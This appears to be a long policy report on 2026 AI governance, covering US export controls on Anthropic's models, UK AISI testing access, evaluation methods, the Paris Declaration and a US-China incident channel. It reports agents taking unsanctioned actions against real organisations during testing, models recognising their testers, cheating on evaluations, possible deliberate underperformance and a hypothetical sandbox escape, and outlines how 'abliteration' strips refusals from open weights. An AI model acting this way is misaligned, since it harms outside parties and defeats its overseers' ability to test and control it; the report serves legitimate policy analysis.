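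On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of semiconductors to China. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

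Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the department relied on. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, § 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision fits the order poorly because the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada.

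It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When a user in Toronto sends a prompt to a server and gets text back, the model's weights stay where they are. Mayer Brown notes that the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their own countries.

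Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases no technology, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from them. The argument is strong on the wording of the rules but weaker on the danger, since a foreign attacker can do harm with a hacking model without possessing its weights. Congress could control remote access by statute, and a bill to do so was already pending.

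Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls by letting a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the American testing office, had examined both the old and the new safeguards.

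In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch.

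These interventions put pressure on developers to use a scheme that was voluntary on paper. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the multi-department review that a licence application gets.

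*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticises this way of governing, in which officials use laws written for other purposes and then negotiate informally. Anthropic also objected to the procedure, though it supports giving the government a statutory power to block unsafe releases. The practical problem for other countries is that they cannot plan for a rule sent in a private letter to someone else. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips pointed out that chip export controls, by contrast, usually set out the restrictions in advance.

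### The September request

AISI had good access until the summer. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. AISI had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the June order, read literally, then barred its British staff from accessing the model.

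Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its September release, and that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

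On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to let US agencies test first. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official called it "our policy with every new frontier model". Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed, so it is unclear whether the request was why it withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment. At launch it had said it was working with the government to give more partners access, including foreign ones.

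The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. When Bloomberg asked how durable the agreement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit, but he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

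### What a government evaluation involves

The simplest form of access is the interface that customers use, with the normal safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. Developers can also switch the safeguards off to show what an attacker could get by bypassing them. With the weights, testers could retrain the model or study its internal workings, but a thief who stole their copy could keep it permanently, so developers have strong reasons to refuse. In July, AISI tested versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that their developers do not sell, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

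AISI's published work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, persuasion, the strength of safeguards, and whether a model would sabotage safety research. For example, the first part of its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 consisted of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these figures.

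In the second part, GPT-5.5 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. No model had yet completed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. The test took place in a controlled environment, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public version.

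If the steps are independent, the model needs about 95% reliability at each one to complete all 32 in 20% of attempts. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of the time.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If the true success rate is exactly 20%, a second laboratory repeating the test has an 11% chance of seeing no successes (0.8^10) and a 12% chance of seeing four or more. One laboratory could therefore report that a model cannot carry out the attack while another reports that it succeeds 40% of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

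Testers rarely have much time, even with the 30 days the American order allows. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April, according to Tech Policy Press's *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*.

AISI cannot stop a release, so its influence depends mainly on how others use its results. Two days after AISI published the Mythos results, ministers used them to warn companies about cyberattacks in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The letter also cited AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

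The US government has more power to act on a bad result, as it showed in June, but it is more secretive about its methods. Agreements with developers allow CAISI to test models before and after release. The White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, so only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold at which a model falls under the June order is classified.

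### Who should test first

The American argument starts from the advantage a strong hacking model gives whoever has it first. American hospitals and power companies need time to find and fix their weaknesses before more people get the tool. The US government also has a duty to protect them that no foreign institute shares. Every extra laboratory that holds a version without safeguards is another place the model could escape from.

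AISI's own testing provided some evidence for this last concern. On 28 July it ran a single cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters disabled. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so the incident is a better argument for stronger sandboxes everywhere than for withholding models from foreigners.

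The order of testing matters because time before release is short. If US agencies take the full 30 days and the developer then releases the model, British testers get no time with it beforehand. If US agencies had sole access for only the first ten days, both could test it for the remaining twenty. This would address most of the American concern, provided that the most urgent repairs take days rather than months.

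In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the British government argues that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain needs its own scientific understanding of them. British banks and hospitals face the same attackers as their American counterparts, but the American order gives them no right to a warning. If Britain relied on American testing, it would also have to trust conclusions based on a framework it may not be allowed to read.

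A second tester can also help when a government and a developer disagree. In June, the Commerce Department considered a jailbreak a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work. Both had a stake in the answer. AISI had tested the safeguards involved and had less to gain either way, so it could have given a useful third opinion.

The British position is weak because it depends on goodwill. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI. That is harder if Washington can decide which models British experts see. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the British market is much smaller than the EU's, and companies might delay releasing their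 models in Britain.

### The international network

Britain and the United States have shown that they can test models at the same time. Their institutes agreed in April 2024 to run joint tests, and by the end of that year they had jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to AISI. Kimi K3's weights are public, so the institutes did not need permission to test it. Two months later the White House asked for its head start on American models.

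A wider group of governments works together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. China is not a member. A British minister told Parliament that AISI has coordinated the network since December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

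The network's joint tests help members improve their methods, much as measurement laboratories each weigh the same piece of metal and compare results. No government has to act on the scores. In the first round, in late 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran common tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. A second round examined how well models' safeguards work in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

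A model's score can change with the language of the test. Developers train models largely on English text, so a model may fail to recognise a request for help with fraud when it is written in Swahili. It may also understand the request less well and give worse help. Testers often use another model to grade the answers, and that model may make more mistakes in Swahili too. A surprising score could therefore come from the model, the translation or the grader.

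A model may refuse a hacking task until the tester explains in the prompt that the exercise is authorised. A laboratory that leaves out this explanation could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Tooling, the software that lets an agent run commands, keep notes and try again, can make an even larger difference. In the 32-step simulation, if better tools raised the success rate per step from 95% to 98%, the chance of finishing would rise from about 19% to 52%. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Two institutes that set different limits on computing power could therefore disagree about whether a new model is a breakthrough.

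### What it would take to recognise foreign evaluations

The EU recognizes Turkish test certificates on the basis of a shared law, but governments have no such law for frontier models. To accept each other's evaluations, they would first have to agree on what a laboratory had tested. Each result would need to identify the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how much computing power the testers allowed, and it would lapse after a substantial update. The Paris Declaration's promise to publish findings in a standard format could make these details easier to compare.

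A legal decision would also have to depend on the test result. Neither British law nor US federal law requires a test before release, although some bills in Congress would change that. The EU comes closest to having a use for foreign results because its Code of Practice calls for independent evaluation. The Commission could, for instance, say when it would accept AISI's work for that purpose.

Secrecy makes it harder for governments to recognise each other's test results. A good test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon contains clues about how to build one, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass. Institutes therefore can't publish all their tests, yet a government will hesitate to accept a pass from abroad without seeing the test behind it. Officials with security clearance could inspect each other's tests in private. Four of the network's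 members already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, so recognition might start with them, which would leave out other members such as Kenya and Singapore.

When access is voluntary, a developer could give its model to a lenient institute and withhold it from a strict one. An institute that depends on developers' permission also has a reason to soften its criticism of them. AISI has resisted this pressure at least once. On 28 September, days after the White House's request became public, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

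Members' budgets also differ greatly. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded body of its kind, while a country with few testers would mostly accept other countries' results without being able to check them. A small country may still benefit from getting expert results for little money, but it would have little say over which risks the larger institutes study. A South Korean official told MLex that the way developers release models like Mythos has already caused unease among national institutes.

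The hardest obstacle is that models can behave differently when tested. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that can identify its tester could behave well only for that tester. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so institutes would need to agree whether a task solved by cheating counts as solved.

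Using the same tests everywhere makes results comparable, but it also makes models more likely to recognise the tests. Institutes could instead share a small set of tasks, to check that their methods give consistent results, and keep the rest of their tests different and secret.

Governments could accept each other's findings that a model is dangerous before they accept findings that one is safe. If AISI shows that a model can break into a simulated company network, Canada has little need to repeat the test, provided it can read the record and rule out cheating. If the model fails, it may have had poor tools or too little computing power, or it may have done badly on purpose. A Canadian regulator could therefore act at once on a British warning but still want its own test before accepting that a model is safe.

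## The Paris Declaration and the record of voluntary commitments

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, promising to work on how governments share warnings and on a common understanding of the terms used in them. Governments need both to act on each other's warnings. The declaration is not legally binding, so its value depends on whether the signatories keep their word. AI companies have made similar promises since 2023, and researchers have checked how well they kept several of them.

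### Who signed

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting to follow up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including the US treasury secretary and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

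The official text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The Canadian government published its own list on the day of the meeting, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). That list did not include Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, so those three governments appear to be late additions. It also named four civil-society groups and a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Sakana is missing from the Dutch list of 10 November, so its position is unclear. The declaration remained open to new signatures.

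*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part. xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from the list. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to voluntary promises as such. Australia and Germany are absent too, though their leaders had endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. Some signatory companies are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters.

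### The three commitments

The signatories first commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They set no date for it and describe most of its contents in the conditional. Common technical standards "would" support the framework, and a shared public repository "could" include test protocols and results. They are firmer about publication and "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Outsiders will be able to see whether these findings appear. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", so a company could withhold an embarrassing result about hacking by calling it sensitive, which in some cases would be accurate.

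The second commitment is to accountability according to each party's role. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds no new duty where a standard is already law or where none exists, but it could matter where a country recognises a standard set elsewhere. Britain, for example, has no standard of its own for frontier models, but it could recognise the EU's Code of Practice and hold the signatories to that.

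Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The Medicare breach would probably have been too small to count as large-scale. Developers make the most detailed promises, but those promises vary a lot in strength.

| Subject | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit to disclose" | Firm, but without a date |
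| Independent evaluation | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Hedged |
| Means to shut a model down, including in training and internal use | "Commit to implement" | Firm, for operations "within their control" |
| Company governance with independent oversight | "Committed to working on" | Promises effort, not a result |
| Real-time monitoring of emergent capabilities | "Recognize the importance" | No action promised |
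| Removal of a model's safeguards by others | "Acknowledge the risk" | No action promised |

The promise on independent evaluation has a second qualification. Developers will support it only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives outside evaluators a few days of access before release could continue as before.

The disclosure commitment covers only "known" risks, so it is most useful when a company searches hard for them. Developers could have closed this gap by committing to monitor emergent capabilities, but they agreed only that such monitoring is important.

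The shutdown promise is more concrete. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US Congress, it also covers training and internal use. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach weeks after it happened, when there was nothing left to shut down.

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published. People who have the weights can also remove the model's refusals through "abliteration". They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that accompanies a refusal, and edit the weights to suppress it. The edited model keeps most of its other abilities. The Paris Declaration mentions abliteration but promises no countermeasure, probably because nobody has a reliable one. Several signatories, including Mistral, publish model weights.

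The third commitment, to information sharing and early warning, would have mattered most in the summer of 2026, but it is the vaguest. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including early signs of serious harm. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They mention sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but not with victims outside these groups, such as the moderators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

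The one firm promise governments make under this heading is to offer whistleblowers a confidential channel for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. That promise will be hard to keep for employees abroad. Canada can give an engineer in San Francisco a secure channel, but American law determines whether her employer may fire her for using it, and California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign authorities.

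### What became of the Seoul commitments

The best precedent for the declaration is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese developers. They promised to assess their models' risks, define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain in advance what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, which is a much stronger commitment than any in the Paris text.

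The companies were also to publish safety frameworks before the next major summit, in February 2025. No public body was responsible for checking, so outside researchers kept count. Four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By November 2025 at least twelve had published or announced one, more than half of them during 2025, according to the second key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline may have helped, although the EU and California were also drafting laws on frameworks that year. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published anything.

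Twelve of the twenty signatories produced frameworks, a fulfilment rate of 60%, but that rate doesn't measure what the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing anything.

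Most of the twelve scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Several measured a model's danger relative to what competitors had already released. If every company does this, each can relax its standards because another has, and none has to be the first to openly abandon a threshold.

The researchers graded companies' documents, not their conduct. This is an important limitation because a company may be careful in practice despite a vague framework, or may ignore an excellent one.

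Companies can also change what they promised. Anthropic, the company with the highest score, had pledged never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient, which was its version of the strictest promise from Seoul. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, a newsletter from the French AI-risk think tank CeSIA, noted that Anthropic dropped this flagship commitment in February 2026.

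Smaller changes are harder to follow. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog of a separate framework that Anthropic uses for legal compliance. Anthropic revised its risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026. The June version, which changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, is dated one day before the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and the new wording may have been better, so the timing doesn't show that it loosened a threshold to fit its new models. But the earlier versions were not on the portal when the researchers collected the documents, so readers there could see that a threshold had changed without being able to compare the two texts.

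### The White House promises of 2023 and the Hiroshima code

Some companies had made earlier promises to the Biden White House in 2023, which allow a better test of conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

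The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had joined only in July 2024. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies probably protect their weights better than their scores suggest, since describing the defences in public could help a thief. Companies also get full marks for things they would have done anyway, so the results do not show how much the promises changed what companies did.

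The G7 countries chose a different method for the Hiroshima Process, which they began in May 2023. According to *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how AI governance treats gender, the process produced guiding principles, which include reporting incidents, and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) notes that the code recommends that developers share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities, "intended or unintended". Much of the third Paris commitment therefore repeats what the G7 had asked of companies three years earlier.

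In February 2025 the OECD added a framework for companies to report how they follow the code, and it issued a second version in May 2026. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. It also has no question about which risks a company faces. Readers therefore cannot tell from a report whether a company's description of its risk management is accurate or covers its main risks. Because the answers are unverified, they cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate like the one for the White House promises.

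Saeri and colleagues also studied which AI risks companies disclose voluntarily. They read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 risks each one acknowledged. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination but only 15% mentioned misalignment. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed, and the team collected the documents early in 2026, before the summer's breaches. Even so, the gap suggests that companies tend to disclose familiar risks, while the Paris Declaration is largely about unfamiliar ones.

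### Do declarations lead to laws?

CeSIA, which also co-wrote the open letter on enforcement of the EU's AI Act, objected that the Paris text has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's announcement also set out no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In February, after delegations from more than 80 countries met in New Delhi, CeSIA had already complained of "zero constraint" in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. Getting more governments to sign would not by itself answer CeSIA's objection.

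Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, supports everything in the Paris text but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The figures from Seoul and the White House only partly support him. Companies kept many of their promises, especially those that were easy to keep or good for their reputation. Several developers have also delayed or restricted a release after their own tests, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is otherwise very critical of voluntary commitments. Its main criticism is that companies define safety, test themselves against that definition and then interpret the results.

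One could reply to CeSIA that declarations prepare the way for law. In 2023 the companies told the White House that they would follow their commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so even they treated the promises as temporary.

The safety framework is the clearest example of a voluntary commitment that became law. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes how governments then used these companies' practice as a model for the Seoul commitments. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Two months later, California required large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts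 as a violation. New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

The Seoul summit probably helped turn the practice of a few companies into something governments expected of all developers. This history doesn't prove that the summit caused the laws, since three large developers already had frameworks that legislators could have copied directly. The laws can also apply to companies that broke their commitments. A Chinese developer that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe must manage that risk under the AI Act, whether or not it published the framework it promised in Seoul.

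But legislators adopted only part of the promise. California and New York require publication but do not ban dangerous releases, so the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous remains mainly in the EU's voluntary Code. Publication is easier to require by law because officials can check whether a document exists. To enforce a promise not to deploy, they would need to know what the company's tests had found and be confident enough to dispute its conclusions.

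Declarations are also a slow way to prepare for law. California's law took effect 20 months after the Seoul summit. At that pace, the Paris promises would become enforceable in July 2028. If AISI is right that frontier capabilities double every four months, they would double five times in those 20 months.

Saeri and colleagues draw a more encouraging comparison with climate reporting. Companies at first disclosed their emissions inconsistently. An expert task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and regulators later built mandatory standards on them. After Britain made emissions figures compulsory in listed companies' annual reports, the companies covered reduced their emissions by roughly 8% compared with similar European firms. The voluntary stage gave regulators a shared vocabulary, and the repository and standard format promised in Paris could do the same, but the measured cut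 in emissions came after reporting became a legal duty.

In the meantime, the signatories could make their promises easier to check with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part. For the Paris Declaration, that would be by 9 May 2027. Britain holds the G20 presidency that year and wants to put AI near the top of the agenda, so it could present the results to a group that includes the United States and China.

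## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, both stayed out of the Paris Declaration. They have been negotiating a separate channel through which each government would warn the other about serious AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on it in September 2026. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November and that officials still relied mostly on direct contact with each other.

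### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) used more general language, beginning with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Trump mentioned guardrails to reporters on the flight home, but The Next Web treated this as a procedural signal more than a policy announcement.

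A concrete proposal followed on 20 September, when US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out export controls on chips. The omission made agreement easier because the two sides did not have to settle their largest technology dispute first.

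American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round before the Biden administration ended. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, mistakenly described talks held the month the article was published as the countries' first AI dialogue.

After Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI and its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

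The US and Chinese accounts differed on what to call the technology. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's switch to the term and "attaches importance" to it. Neither phrase commits China to using the term. The difference could matter if anyone drafts rules for the channel. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was not superintelligent in any ordinary sense, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting a similar case could argue that the agreement didn't cover it.

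The leaders also wanted different things from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi asked the two countries to work together against misuse of AI and to keep it under human control. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position.

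In the week before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said officials would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Shared testing would be the more ambitious step, since even Britain and the United States have had trouble arranging it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC News that both leaders favoured guardrails "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said "we didn't get into definitions", according to Townhall's *Here's When Trump Will Do a Full Recap* (2026). The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails".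 KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that nobody had announced what these would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

On 20 November, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's remark about human control, as Global Times reported it, did not mention military operations.

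The understanding Bessent described has a precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts. The newer understanding covers many more operations but may require less human control, because an officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in an hour is still "involved". It would also be hard to verify, since a missile launch looks the same from outside whether or not an officer considered it carefully.

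### How a warning would work

The announcements do not specify what procedure would apply if, for example, an agent being tested at an American company escaped its sandbox and entered the network of a power company in Guangdong, China.

The governments would first need a rule on whether this triggers a notice. If the rule requires serious harm, as most of California's incident categories do, the warning will arrive too late to prevent that harm. If every unauthorised entry counts, officials may receive more notices than they can read. OpenAI alone had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents by October. A workable compromise might require a notice when an agent has entered essential services abroad, or any other foreign system if the developer cannot confirm that the agent has stopped. The September proposal sets a higher threshold, a threat to national security, which the Medicare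 breach would probably not have met.

The developer is likely to learn of an incident first, so the US government can warn China only if the company reports it. No federal statute requires the company to do that, and California does not have to share the reports it receives under SB 53 with the federal government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the channel in September, but to work it would also need technical staff on duty at night who can interpret server logs.

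How quickly a warning arrives depends mostly on what happens before it reaches the channel. In the Medicare case, a hotline between governments would not have shortened the 84 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia. A rule requiring developers to tell their own government within a day of discovery would have removed most of the last 29 of those days.

A useful first notice can be short. The power company needs to know when the agent got in, which machines it reached, whether it is still active, which internet addresses it uses and whom to call. The developer can explain the cause in a later report, since having to explain the agent's behaviour first would probably delay the notice by weeks.

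Chinese defenders might also see the intrusion first and suspect the American military. They would then want to ask whether the agent came from a laboratory, and the channel would need a deadline for the answer. Many such questions would be false alarms. Suppose defenders investigate 1,000 intrusions a year, of which 10 come from escaped agents. A screening method that catches 90% of the escaped agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other intrusions would produce 9 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alerts would be correct. Each notice should therefore state how confident the sender is, and the sender should be able to withdraw it without embarrassment.

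Secrecy is harder to deal with because a notice that explains how the agent broke in also shows the recipient how to break into similar systems. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report weaknesses in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American security researchers suspect that China's intelligence services benefit from these reports. The US National Security Agency has also kept weaknesses secret for its own use. The sender could give the victim enough information to shut the agent out and withhold the technique until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

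A government whose spies were caught in a foreign network could also falsely claim that an experimental agent had escaped. The recipient would want to see the developer's records before believing this, and the developer might refuse because the records reveal how its models work. A notice can therefore reduce the danger of misunderstanding only if the recipient has some way to check it.

### Nuclear accidents and hotlines

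A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer, and it took effect in October.

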